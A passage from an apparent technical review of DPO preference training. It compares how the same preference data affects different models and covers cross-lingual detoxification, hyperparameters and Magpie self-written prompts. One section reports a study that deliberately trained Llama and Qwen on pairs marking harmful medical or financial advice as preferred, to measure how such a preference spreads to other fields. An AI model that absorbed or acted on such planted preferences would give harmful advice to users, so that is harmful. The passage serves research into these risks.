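All six models improved greatly, including the two Llama models, which had been trained on little text in languages other than English. The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues trained less than 2% of their parameters but all the parameters of the two smallest. The training also made every model's text less fluent and most models' text less varied. It doesn't seem to have harmed general ability, since the larger BLOOM model's scores on three standard tests in four languages changed by less than a point.

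Li and colleagues also examined the models' neurons to find the reason. Some neurons become active when the preceding text is toxic, whatever its language, and then make toxic words more likely in several languages. DPO in English makes these neurons less active, which lowers toxicity in the other languages too. These neurons resemble the single shared parameter in the invented example, except that speakers of every language want them to change in the same direction.

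After preference training in English, mGPT's toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, which the model represents less like English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by testing how well the model's internal representations match sentences with their translations, and found that it strongly predicted how well the training carried over to each language. The test needs no preference labels, so a team could run it before training.

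They contrast their finding with earlier work in which transfer was poor. Preference training on mostly English data had made other models worse at answering questions in other languages, and training to refuse malicious instructions in English had carried over only weakly, even to a widely used language such as Chinese. Perhaps avoiding abuse transfers more easily because the model only has to suppress something, whereas it has to understand the request in the new language to answer usefully or judge well when to refuse.

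Separate reward models can also transfer between languages. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on preferences in one language and used it to align language models in others, for summarisation and open-ended dialogue. In some settings, people preferred the aligned model to the unaligned one in over 70% of comparisons. A reward model trained on a different language sometimes gave better results than one trained on the target language.

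DPO's implicit reward is a riskier basis for this because it depends so much on particular words. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the implicit reward of a model already aligned in English to score answers in other languages, and they reduce the mismatch by keeping the instruction in English. They then use the scores to label new DPO pairs in those languages, so the model trains on target prompts for which nobody has collected preferences.

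## Why the same preference data helps one model and hurts another

After DPO on preference pairs from an engineers' forum, OLMo's answers to cooking questions got worse, while Llama's hardly changed. Djuhera and colleagues looked for differences like this on a larger scale by training eight models on each of five public preference sets. One set, Code-Preference-Pairs, contains only programming problems, so twelve of their fourteen tests are out of domain for it. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost after training on it. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to.

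| | HumanEval | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande | IFEval | Average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +12.75 | −9.90 | −6.47 | −2.55 | +0.07 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +11.88 | +0.34 | −2.69 | +2.99 | +1.56 |
| Apertus-8B | +11.00 | −4.95 | −6.08 | +1.07 | +0.16 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +9.88 | −2.82 | −1.21 | +0.82 | +1.47 |
| SmolLM-3-3B | +14.87 | −2.56 | −5.62 | −7.07 | −0.69 |
| Instella-3B | +7.72 | −1.36 | −5.36 | −2.04 | +0.19 |
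| SmolLM-2-1.7B | +1.22 | −2.05 | −2.97 | −7.75 | −1.41 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +12.73 | +0.26 | −1.29 | +2.79 | +2.01 |

Every model improved at programming, although SmolLM-2 still solved only four of HumanEval's 164 problems, up from two. Every model also got worse at WinoGrande. On IFEval, four models gained and four lost, and models from the same family changed in the same direction. Both OLMo models gained, and both SmolLM models lost more than seven points.

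Llama's average rose by 0.07 points even though its ARC-Challenge score fell by almost ten. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the choice of questions can't explain a loss this large. Evaluation software usually scores ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed options. The lower score shows that DPO changed those probabilities, but the model's written answers about science may have suffered less.

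Llama also made large gains on unrelated tests. Its TruthfulQA score rose by 9.31 points after training on programming pairs, while Qwen's rose by 0.46. Outside programming, none of Qwen's scores moved by more than three points. The programming pairs therefore changed Llama's behaviour on other prompts much more than Qwen's, with both gains and losses.

The similarity of the paired answers is a more plausible cause of Llama's losses than wrong labels. When Djuhera and colleagues removed the pairs whose order their reward model disputed, Llama's ARC-Challenge score after DPO rose only from 45.05 to 45.54. In many of these pairs, both answers contain working code and the chosen one only adds comments. Razin, Malladi and colleagues found that training on pairs a model represents as similar can shift probability to unintended answers. Llama may represent these pairs as more similar than Qwen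 does, which could be tested by computing CHES, Razin and colleagues' measure of this similarity, for both models.

### Dataset rankings change with the model

The other four sets are TuluDPO, ORPO (which shares its name with a training method), UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. TuluDPO, a broad mixture of about 270,000 pairs, gave the highest average of the five for all eight models. The ranking of the other four sets varied by model. Programming pairs gave a higher average than HelpSteer, a small set of mostly general requests, for Qwen and both OLMo models, but a lower one for the other five.

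The differences are larger on individual tests.

| Preference set | Llama, IFEval | Qwen, IFEval | Llama, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 72.45 | 68.06 | 46.84 | 51.64 |
| TuluDPO | 80.35 | 78.04 | 56.78 | 54.46 |
| ORPO | 71.65 | 73.02 | 52.26 | 53.53 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.59 | 75.74 | 50.26 | 53.95 |
| HelpSteer | 73.93 | 70.16 | 47.43 | 52.27 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 69.90 | 71.05 | 56.15 | 52.10 |

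On IFEval, HelpSteer was the second-best set for Llama and the worst for Qwen. On TruthfulQA, the programming pairs were second-best for Llama and worst for Qwen. Some of these gaps are small enough to be noise, since IFEval has only 541 prompts and a standard error of about two points. Qwen's 5.58-point gap between UltraFeedback and HelpSteer is less likely to be noise.

Djuhera and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to their mix of tasks, the quality of their prompts and the consistency of their labels. This could explain why TuluDPO did well with every model, but not why the other datasets rank differently from one model to another, since the data are the same for every model.

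The results for ORPO and UltraFeedback on the six models other than Llama and Qwen can't be used here, because the published summary gives each dataset the average scores that the detailed tables give the other. One dataset raised SmolLM-3's average from 46.61 to 49.55 and the other lowered it to 45.69, but it is unclear which dataset had which effect.

Training settings also differed among those six models. Llama and Qwen shared the same SFT data and the same DPO settings, while Djuhera and colleagues took the settings for the others from each developer's own paper. OLMo-2-1B had a learning rate five times Llama's and a $\beta$ of 0.5 instead of 5, which may be why it changed so much for the better. (These values of $\beta$ look high because this version of the loss divides each answer's log-ratio by its length. For an answer of 300 tokens, a $\beta$ of 5 is equivalent to about 0.017 in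 ordinary DPO.)

### Harmful advice in Llama and Qwen

An unwanted preference can also spread to new domains. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on the same 1,000 pairs from either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as chosen. It then counted how often each model gave the harmful answer a higher probability per token on pairs from other fields, such as law and careers.

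| | Llama, medical pairs | Llama, financial pairs | Qwen, medical pairs | Qwen, financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.9% | 57.5% | 46.7% | 49.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 72.2% | 31.0% | 31.9% |
| Reward model | 86.0% | 94.9% | 91.4% | 95.1% |

Before training, Llama favoured the harmful answer in only 13% of financial pairs and 34% of career pairs. After DPO, Llama favoured the harmful answer in about two thirds or more of the pairs from fields it had not trained on. Qwen still favoured the harmless answer in more than two thirds of those pairs.

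SFT left Qwen favouring harmful answers much more often than DPO did, so Qwen isn't simply resistant to this data. In Llama, DPO had the larger effect. When the researchers turned the same two models into reward models, both applied the harmful preference to nearly all the new fields (bottom row). Qwen can evidently represent the preference, but DPO made its probabilities reflect it much less. The test compares probabilities for prepared answers, so neither model would necessarily write harmful advice as often as these percentages suggest.

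### Three models and two sources of answers

Sun and colleagues ran two rounds of DPO on three models. They kept UltraFeedback's prompts and varied only the answers, using either the dataset's off-policy answers or new answers from the current model in each round. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through SFT and RLHF. The Zephyr version they used was Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat. They gave Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, the same SFT before the experiment. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

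| First round | Second round | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| On-policy | None | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

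Llama gained three times as much from its own answers as from the dataset's. In the first round, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the dataset's answers as from its own, but after that round its own answers became four times as effective. Phi-2 gained almost nothing from either source.

Sun and colleagues explain this by proposing that alignment has two stages. In the first, "preference injection", a model rarely writes good answers, so comparing its own attempts teaches it little about what people prefer, and it needs diverse answers from elsewhere. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", the model can already write good answers and benefits most from high-quality ones. On this account, Llama was in the second stage from the start, Zephyr entered it after a round of off-policy training, and Phi-2 never left the first.

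Another test separates the effect of answer quality from that of answer source. Llama-3 generated a new pair of answers to every prompt, and Zephyr trained on them. These answers were off-policy for Zephyr but better than the dataset's, as a randomly picked Llama-3 answer had a length-controlled win rate of 58.84% against UltraFeedback's chosen answer. In the first round, they raised Zephyr's score only to 13.53, about as much as its own answers did. In the second round, after off-policy training, they raised it from 20.77 to 29.32, while the dataset's answers raised it to 23.77. The better answers helped more in the second round than in the first, as the account predicts.

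The benefit in the first stage may come from contrast between the two answers in a pair. Sun and colleagues measure diversity by the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. That difference was large for UltraFeedback, whose pairs come from different models, and close to zero when a single model wrote both answers. The *Olmo 3* technical report (2025) also describes high contrast between the two answers as critical for gains from DPO. A weak model might need a clear difference within each pair more than variety across the dataset.

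Results from two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, gave partial support. Training on off-policy answers worked better than training on on-policy ones in every comparison, which would put both models in the first stage. Qwen rose from 5.41 to 7.24 with off-policy answers and fell to 4.85 with its own. Pythia fell from 1.81 to 1.28 with off-policy answers and to 1.02 with its own, so off-policy data only made the decline smaller.

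The weakest models' scores are hard to interpret because these models win so few comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reports standard errors for ordinary AlpacaEval win rates: 0.54 points for a model that wins 2.43% of comparisons, and about 1.4 points for models that win 18 to 20%. Given errors of that size, Zephyr's gains are clear, but the first-round changes in Phi-2 and Pythia could be due to chance. Even Llama's gain of 3.14 points from off-policy answers is only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference between two such scores.

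The account also doesn't explain why models in the same stage respond so differently. Zephyr and Phi-2 both began in the first stage, but training on the same off-policy answers raised Zephyr's score by 12.65 points and Phi-2's by 0.16. After a round of training on its own answers, Zephyr was in the second stage according to Sun and colleagues' test, but it still gained more from the dataset's answers than from its own. They attribute this to the poor quality of Zephyr's answers.

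The training method matters too. With SLiC-HF, another method that learns from preference pairs, Llama's score rose to 28.88 after a round of training on off-policy answers, then fell to 12.66 after a round on its own answers. The same sequence had worked very well with DPO. Because UltraFeedback's prompts resemble AlpacaEval's, none of these results shows how a model's stage affects its performance on unfamiliar prompts.

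### Gains and losses within one model

The same dataset can also improve a model on some tasks and degrade it on others. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) describe training a 7-billion-parameter model at SaluteDevices with DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs whose answers were off-policy for the model. The trained model beat the starting model 57 to 43 in side-by-side comparisons, but it did worse on some of the ten types of task. They considered these losses unacceptable despite the overall improvement.

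They had tried to prevent such losses by rejecting, before the comparison, any trained model whose scores fell on standard tests such as GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval and MMLU (exam questions on many subjects). The losses appeared in a model that had passed this check.

Answer length may have contributed. The longer answer was the better one in 78% of Kutalev and Markoff's pairs for summarisation, but in only 56% for extracting information from a text. A model that learned from this mixture to write longer answers would suit some tasks better than others. They did not test this for DPO, but they found that a reward model trained on such data struggled to recognise better answers that were shorter.

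A later run on data filtered to suit the model won 64 to 36, with small losses on two types of task. It also used nearly twice as many pairs, a tenth of the learning rate, and two passes instead of one, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the filtering.

### Room for improvement

A weak model has more room to improve, so it might gain from data that can't help a strong one. Zephyr's results fit this explanation, since it started far below Llama and gained four times as much from UltraFeedback's answers. The IFEval scores after DPO on UltraFeedback fit it too, since Qwen started lower than Llama and gained nearly eight points, while Llama gained none.

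However, Llama had room to improve in both cases. Training on its own answers raised its win rate to 34.04, and training on TuluDPO raised its IFEval score by almost eight points. Phi-2 and Pythia had even more room than Zephyr but barely changed. A lack of room also can't explain a loss, such as Llama's ten-point fall on ARC-Challenge, where it started below Qwen.

A related idea is that a dataset harms a model that already writes better answers than the dataset contains. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tests this with preference pairs from UltraFeedback in which models weaker than Llama 3 wrote both answers. SFT on the chosen answers lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score on eight tests from 57.8 to 54.0, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs instead raised the averages to 59.0 and 64.5.

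DPO can learn from the difference between two answers even if the model would write a better answer than either. The smaller model gained more on average, as expected if it had more room to improve, but on IFEval it fell from 76.5 to 76.2 while the larger model rose from 78.2 to 81.1.

### Earlier post-training

The strongest evidence for the effect of earlier training comes from Xu and colleagues, who compared different versions of the same model. They trained CodeLlama-13B on preferences about solutions to APPS, a set of programming problems, and measured the share of problems solved by at least one of five attempts. DPO reached 12.8% when the model had first had SFT on similar data and 0.24% when it had not. PPO reached 15.1% with SFT and 13.8% without it, so the model without SFT was able to learn the task.

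After training on safety preferences with DPO, a model was safe 71.8% of the time if it had first gone through SFT on safe answers, but 55.4% if SFT had used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. PPO scored above 99% from both starting models. These are final scores, so some of the gap between the two DPO models may have existed before preference training. Still, the comparison with PPO suggests that DPO depends more on the starting model.

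Llama and Qwen were trained on the same SFT data, so that data can't explain the contrast between them on programming pairs. It also can't explain the contrast between Llama and OLMo on cooking questions, where Karouzos and colleagues again gave both models the same SFT. Pretraining could still matter. Before DPO, Qwen solved 73% of HumanEval's problems and Llama 58%, so the programming pairs may have required smaller changes to Qwen. But the link isn't simple, because OLMo-2-1B solved only 20% and still lost nothing on ARC-Challenge.

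The type of earlier training may also affect some skills more than others. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) compared DPO and its variants when training started from a model with SFT, a model without SFT, and an instruction-tuned model. Starting from the instruction-tuned model improved truthfulness, but preference training brought only limited gains in complex reasoning.

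### How probable the answers are

If training on improbable answers causes harm, a model should do better with answers that are more probable under that model. Llama did better with its own answers than with the dataset's. Baichuan2-13B got worse at mathematics when trained on pairs containing the official solutions, but improved with solutions from a larger model in the same family, to which it assigned higher probability. Xu and colleagues' results also fit, since SFT on similar data makes the answers in the preference pairs more probable.

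Zephyr is a counterexample. In the first round, it gained 12.65 points from answers by a range of other models and 5.58 from its own. Llama's answers helped Zephyr about as much as Zephyr's own. Whether the answers were its own therefore did not determine how well Zephyr learned.

*DCRM* (2025) provides another counterexample. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored 23.28 on GSM8K before training and 21.51 after training on pairs of its own answers. It scored 23.91 after training with pairs written by Llama 3 and 23.76 with pairs written by Gemma 2.

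Training on pairs that combined answers from Gemma 2 and Mistral gave a score of 22.16 when a reward model chose the better answer in each pair, but 18.62 when the researchers always labelled the same model's answers as better. The answers came from the same two models in both cases, so their improbability can't explain the difference. Fixed labels reward whatever distinguishes one model's writing from the other's, including differences unrelated to quality.

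Training on answers that have low probability under the model seems to make DPO more fragile, but low probability does not seem to determine the result. A large or informative contrast between the preferred and rejected answers can outweigh it, as it apparently did for Zephyr. A misleading contrast can harm a model even when the answers are probable.

### Model size and capacity

Small models did worst in Sun and colleagues' experiments, but size doesn't separate the models that benefited from those that didn't. Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, behaved like the smaller Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Zephyr, about the same size as Pythia, made one of the largest gains. In Djuhera and colleagues' results, programming pairs raised the average score of the smallest model, OLMo-2-1B, the most and lowered that of SmolLM-2-1.7B the most.

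The accuracy of DPO's implicit reward also varied by model. Lin and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF and tested them on other datasets. The implicit reward was 4 to 5 points less accurate than an explicit reward model with Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, but only 1 to 2 points less accurate with Gemma-7B. The gap was smaller for the larger Gemma model, but Mistral-7B's gap was closer to that of Gemma-2B than Gemma-7B.

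Size might matter because a larger model can represent more distinctions. It could learn separate preferences for programming and science questions, instead of sharing too much between them and applying one preference to both. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO can be harmful when a model cannot represent the true reward, and the invented example with one shared parameter shows how the damage could depend on the starting model.

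The experiments offer little direct support for this explanation of the differences between model families. Llama-3.1-8B has more parameters than Qwen-2.5-7B but lost far more on ARC-Challenge. In the harmful-advice experiment, both Llama and Qwen could represent the preference when trained as reward models, yet DPO spread it much further in Llama. The number of parameters may be a poor measure of how much two kinds of prompt share inside a model. A better test would compare the gradients for source and target prompts directly.

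### Learning rate and beta

Any of these differences could also come from training settings that suit one model better than another. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations in one part of this grid were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win an estimated 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points. The worst settings left the model below its starting point, although the data were the same.

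The best settings for one model size did not reliably carry over to others. The best learning rate rose between model sizes of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, then fell for larger models. When Mahadik and colleagues replaced their preference data with UltraFeedback and kept the same starting models, the best settings changed again. A comparison that uses the same learning rate and $\beta$ for all models may therefore use settings that suit one model much better than another.

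Sun and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.01 for all their models. At that $\beta$, Liu and colleagues' Mistral model reached its best score on UltraFeedback, while Tulu 2 fell below its starting score. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* similarly found that the best settings for its DPO variants differed between Zephyr-7B and the SmolLM2 family.

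*SimPO* (2024) reports that a lower learning rate reduced the harm in one case. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model. After its developers released versions of Llama-3 trained on UltraFeedback prompts with regenerated answers, users reported lower scores on MMLU and GSM8K. A higher learning rate had made the models better at chat but worse at some of what these tests measure. A lower rate preserved more of these abilities but made the models slightly worse at chat. Gemma-2-9B, trained on the same prompts with its own answers, kept its scores on both tests while improving at chat.

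The best training settings can also depend on the test. Mahadik and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model did best at chat with a learning rate of $4\times10^{-7}$, but did best on a group of fixed tests, including ARC-Challenge and GSM8K, with a rate five times higher. *Olmo 3* likewise reports that performance on different kinds of task peaks after different amounts of preference training. One pass over TuluDPO involves several times as many updates as one pass over a smaller set, so rankings of whole datasets partly reflect how long each model was trained.

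### Templates, length and small differences

Model families also differ in their chat templates, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. A model trained on one template may give ordinary answers a low probability under another, and preference training then has to teach it the format as well as the preference. Tests can have the same problem if their prompts lack the template used to train the model. Comparing two families usually means changing the template as well as the model, so a fair test should confirm that each starting model works properly with the format used in training and evaluation.

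Correcting for answer length can change whether a model appears to have improved. After DPO on off-policy answers, the correction turned Llama's apparent decline into a gain. It did the opposite for Pythia, whose ordinary win rate rose from 1.06% to 2.45% while its length-controlled rate fell from 1.81% to 1.28%. The same training lengthened Zephyr's average answer from 824 to 1,903 characters.

Weak models may also be hard for judges to compare. Mahadik and colleagues had two judge models rank the same nine DPO settings by chat quality. The rankings agreed closely for models of 1.7 billion parameters and above, with correlations of at least 0.90. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the correlation was −0.27, so a setting that one judge ranked high could rank low with the other.

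Most published comparisons give one score for each setting, without repeated runs to show how much the result varies by chance. Standard errors based on the number of test questions do not include this variation. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), an earlier study by Djuhera and colleagues, applied the TuluDPO mixture to Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on three different instruction sets. After SFT on the Tulu set, DPO slightly lowered the model's GSM8K score. In their later comparison, DPO raised the score from 76.19 to 79.48 with what appears to be the same model and data.

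## Choosing prompts that match the target use or the model

To avoid a domain gap, a team can choose prompts that resemble either those the model will receive in use or those it already knows. The same prompts may do both for a general chatbot, but the two aims can conflict for a specialised model. The hospital in the first section could collect requests for discharge notes, which match the target use but may be unfamiliar to the model. It could instead use prompts that the model writes itself, but these might rarely mention discharge notes.

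Training on target prompts lets DPO directly shape the answers the team cares about, which the loss otherwise does not determine. Familiar prompts may help indirectly, because the model can probably answer them well already. Its own answers should then make usable pairs, and training should need smaller changes. The evidence so far is stronger for target prompts. In the pseudo-labelling experiment by Karouzos and colleagues, relevant prompts accounted for about sixteen points of Llama's gain on news summaries.

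### One source of prompts at a time

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on prompt choice in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They split UltraFeedback by the origin of its prompts and ran DPO separately on each part, starting from Tülu 2 13B, a Llama 2 model that had gone through SFT. They evaluated the resulting models on 11 tests in six categories. The table omits factual knowledge, where scores hardly changed.

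| Prompts | Pairs | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Full UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| FLAN | 20,939 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 62.4 | 91.3 | 48.9 | 58.9 |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | 50.6 | 47.5 | 59.9 | 89.9 | 48.1 | 58.6 |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | 47.8 | 47.5 | 58.4 | 90.6 | 48.7 | 58.1 |
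| ShareGPT | 19,948 | 49.8 | 43.9 | 60.2 | 87.5 | 50.3 | 57.9 |
| FalseQA | 2,339 | 49.2 | 44.0 | 60.8 | 92.2 | 45.5 | 57.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | 47.6 | 44.5 | 55.7 | 91.6 | 45.4 | 56.7 |

The run in the last row used training prompts from TruthfulQA, which is also the source of the truthfulness score, so its prompts match a test more closely than those of any other run. Yet truthfulness fell slightly in that run, while it rose by almost six points after training on FLAN's conventional language tasks. The TruthfulQA run had only 811 pairs, which may have been too few to change the model much. Training on FalseQA's 2,339 pairs raised truthfulness by 4.2 points.

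ShareGPT's prompts, which come from real users, gave the largest gain in instruction following of any single source but lowered the safety score by 4.3 points. Two sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, whose prompts also come from real users, lowered it much further, to 67.3 and 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. That can't explain the drop with ShareGPT, because GPT-4 graded those answers. Perhaps training on real users' requests more often rewards a model for complying.

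Ivison and colleagues conclude that diverse prompts are important because each source gave the best result in at least one category, although TruthfulQA's prompts led in none. But much of the full set's advantage could come from its size, since it has about three times as many pairs as its largest part. Three other runs used 10,000 prompts each from unrestricted sources and averaged between 57.3 and 58.1. UltraChat and Evol-Instruct did at least as well, each with about the same number of prompts from a single source. However, the three unrestricted runs limited the answers to models of similar strength, which may have weakened the contrast within pairs.

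A related topic doesn't guarantee a gain either. Ivison and colleagues also trained the model on 500,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of forums that includes a large one for programmers, and its coding score fell from 45.1 to 39.6. Training it on about 7,000 pairs of worked solutions to maths problems raised its reasoning score from 47.8 to 49.7 but lowered its truthfulness score by 1.9 points. The datasets also differ in their answers and labels, so the prompts may not have caused these changes.

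### Unlabelled maths prompts

Ivison and colleagues also tested how much unlabelled target prompts improve PPO. Their target was GSM8K, a school mathematics test. They used PPO to train the same model on GSM8K's own training questions, on mathematical prompts from other datasets, or on random prompts from UltraFeedback.

With 70-billion-parameter reward models, PPO on GSM8K's own questions gave large gains, raising the best model's score from 46% to 62%. PPO on the full set of UltraFeedback prompts had already reached 58%, so most of that gain did not require target prompts. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, PPO on either set of mathematical prompts gave worse results than PPO on UltraFeedback's own prompts. The smaller reward model probably scored unfamiliar answers inaccurately, which is the weakness of PPO described in the second section.

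Ivison and colleagues then tried to improve the model more generally by adding mathematical and programming prompts to those from UltraFeedback, keeping the total at 60,908. With the larger reward model, the average score fell from 62.8 to 62.4. They suggest that UltraFeedback already covered these subjects well enough.

The same mixture badly degraded a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. PPO on UltraFeedback's prompts had raised its average score from 61.3 to 65.8, but PPO on the mixed prompts lowered it from 61.3 to 58.9 and cut its reasoning score from 58.6 to 40.6. Ivison and colleagues report only that mixed prompts did not help, and do not explain the drop. This is a single run, but it is another case in which the same prompts had little effect on one model and degraded another.

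### Magpie

A team can also get prompts from an instruction-tuned model. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Magpie* that such a model will write a user's message when given almost no input beyond the chat template's markers.

Normally the model receives the marker that opens the user's turn, the user's message, and the markers that end this turn and open its own. For Magpie, the input stops after the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a request, because that is what usually follows this marker, and stops when it produces an end marker. Sampling repeatedly from the same input gives a different request each time, without example questions or instructions about what to ask.

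To make preference pairs, Xu, Jiang and colleagues select high-quality requests that cover many kinds of task. They put each request into the complete template and sample five answers from the same model. A separate reward model scores the answers, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The same model therefore generates both the prompts and the answers, and no person writes or labels anything.

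Generating requests and answers this way is cheap. Xu, Jiang and colleagues put the cost at $0.12 per thousand requests, including the answers. Running on a server with four graphics processors, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote three million requests in about an hour and a half and answered them in another 50 hours.

### Do these prompts reflect earlier training?

Developers add the template's markers only when they begin instruction training, so text that a model produces after such a marker should resemble the requests in that training data. However, developers often compute the training loss only on the answers, so the model is never directly trained to predict users' messages. Xu, Jiang and colleagues report that the method still works for models trained this way. They hypothesise that the models implicitly memorise the distribution of requests, but they did not test this.

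Llama 3's instruction data is private, so outsiders can't compare it with the requests the model generates. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) makes this comparison for models with public training data. It represents each training example as a vector that captures its meaning, prompts the model with template markers, and searches the training set for the closest match to each output. Many outputs were identical or very close to training examples, both for OLMo 2, where the search covered its SFT data, and for Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning.

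This is good evidence that template prompts recover earlier training data, but it doesn't show that they recover it in the right proportions. A model might often repeat a few memorable examples and almost never produce others that were equally common in its training. The proportions would also need to match for the prompts to represent that training.

### Magpie's results with DPO

In 2024, Xu, Jiang and colleagues used these prompts to train the pretrained Llama-3-8B, first with SFT on 300,000 filtered requests and answers and then with DPO on 100,000 pairs. One version used data from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They compared both with a model trained on UltraChat and UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests.

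| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on UltraChat | 8.29 | 3.6 |
| The same, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 18.36 | 14.8 |
| SFT on Magpie data from the 8B model | 22.66 | 14.9 |
| The same, then DPO on Magpie pairs | 45.48 | 35.9 |
| SFT on Magpie data from the 70B model | 25.08 | 18.9 |
| The same, then DPO on Magpie pairs | 50.10 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 | 20.6 |

DPO raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by about 23 to 25 points with Magpie pairs and by 10 with UltraFeedback. When the 8B model wrote all the prompts and answers, the final model scored nearly twice as high as the 8B model.

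This difference cannot be attributed to the prompts, because the two DPO runs also differed in their SFT data, the number of pairs, the models that wrote the answers and the method of labelling them. Llama 3's answers were much better than most of those in UltraFeedback, which alone could account for much of the gap.

The experiment also doesn't test whether a model learns best from its own prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the prompts, but the model trained on them was pretrained Llama-3-8B, which had never been through the post-training they matched. A direct test would have one instruction-tuned model answer both its own prompts and UltraFeedback's, with the same reward model and number of pairs for each set.

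### What self-written prompts leave out

Magpie's prompts contain few reasoning problems. Xu, Jiang and colleagues attribute Llama-3-8B's low GSM8K score to this shortage. After SFT on the 70B model's data, it scored 47.92, below the 50.57 it reached with UltraChat. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, can tell the model that it is a chatbot for mathematics and describe what its users ask. They used this method to produce 150,000 extra requests about mathematics, code and reasoning. Adding these raised the GSM8K score to 63.08, still well below Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 71.72. These results are from SFT, and DPO might give different ones.

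This kind of steering partly reconciles the two aims, since the hospital could have a model write requests for discharge notes. But those requests would only approximate what clinicians write. If the model was trained on few discharge notes, its requests may be tidier or more generic than real ones, and training on them would close only part of the domain gap. Specialised models may produce more realistic prompts in their own fields, and Xu, Jiang and colleagues also collected prompts from models built for code and mathematics.

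Generating requests takes little compute compared with answering them, so the team can cover a rare topic by generating many requests and answering only the relevant ones. If one request in 10,000 concerns discharge notes, generating ten million requests at the speed reported for the 8B model would take about five hours and yield a thousand relevant ones. Oversampling can't help with topics that never appear in the model's requests.

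Prompts that a model writes for itself may also differ from those of real users. Xu, Jiang and colleagues reply that their mix of tasks is similar to what people ask for. More than half of the 70B model's requests seek information, and the next most common categories are creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. The researchers also plotted the requests on a two-dimensional map of meaning and found that they covered the areas occupied by three other synthetic datasets. Neither check is very demanding, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct sorted the requests into categories and the three comparison datasets were written largely by models.

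Real users also make harmful requests, but a safety classifier flagged less than 1% of Magpie's data. Although this low share is convenient for a public dataset, it gives a model little training in refusing. A team that cares about refusals would have to add harmful prompts separately.

One way to keep prompts close to what users ask is to start from real ones. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) begins with about 4,000 requests selected from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It shows a model two of these at a time and asks for a new one of the same kind. In one version, the model writes 32 candidates for every two examples, and only the one that an automatic quality filter scores highest is kept. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs for each method, so that no method had the advantage of more pairs.

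Even with real examples to imitate, the model wrote more complex prompts than people do, and these led to longer answers. *CoT-Self-Instruct* warns that answers can then keep getting longer during training because the judge that labels the pairs often prefers the longer one. Changing only the prompts can therefore also change what the preference labels reward.

### The same pipeline with different prompts

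*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of prompts by applying the same procedure to four collections of them. For every prompt, 30 open models wrote answers, a selection method picked two, and Qwen 3 235B judged which was better. The researchers then used DPO to train the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on these pairs. The table shows how many points each combination added to the model's average of 50.6 on GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2.

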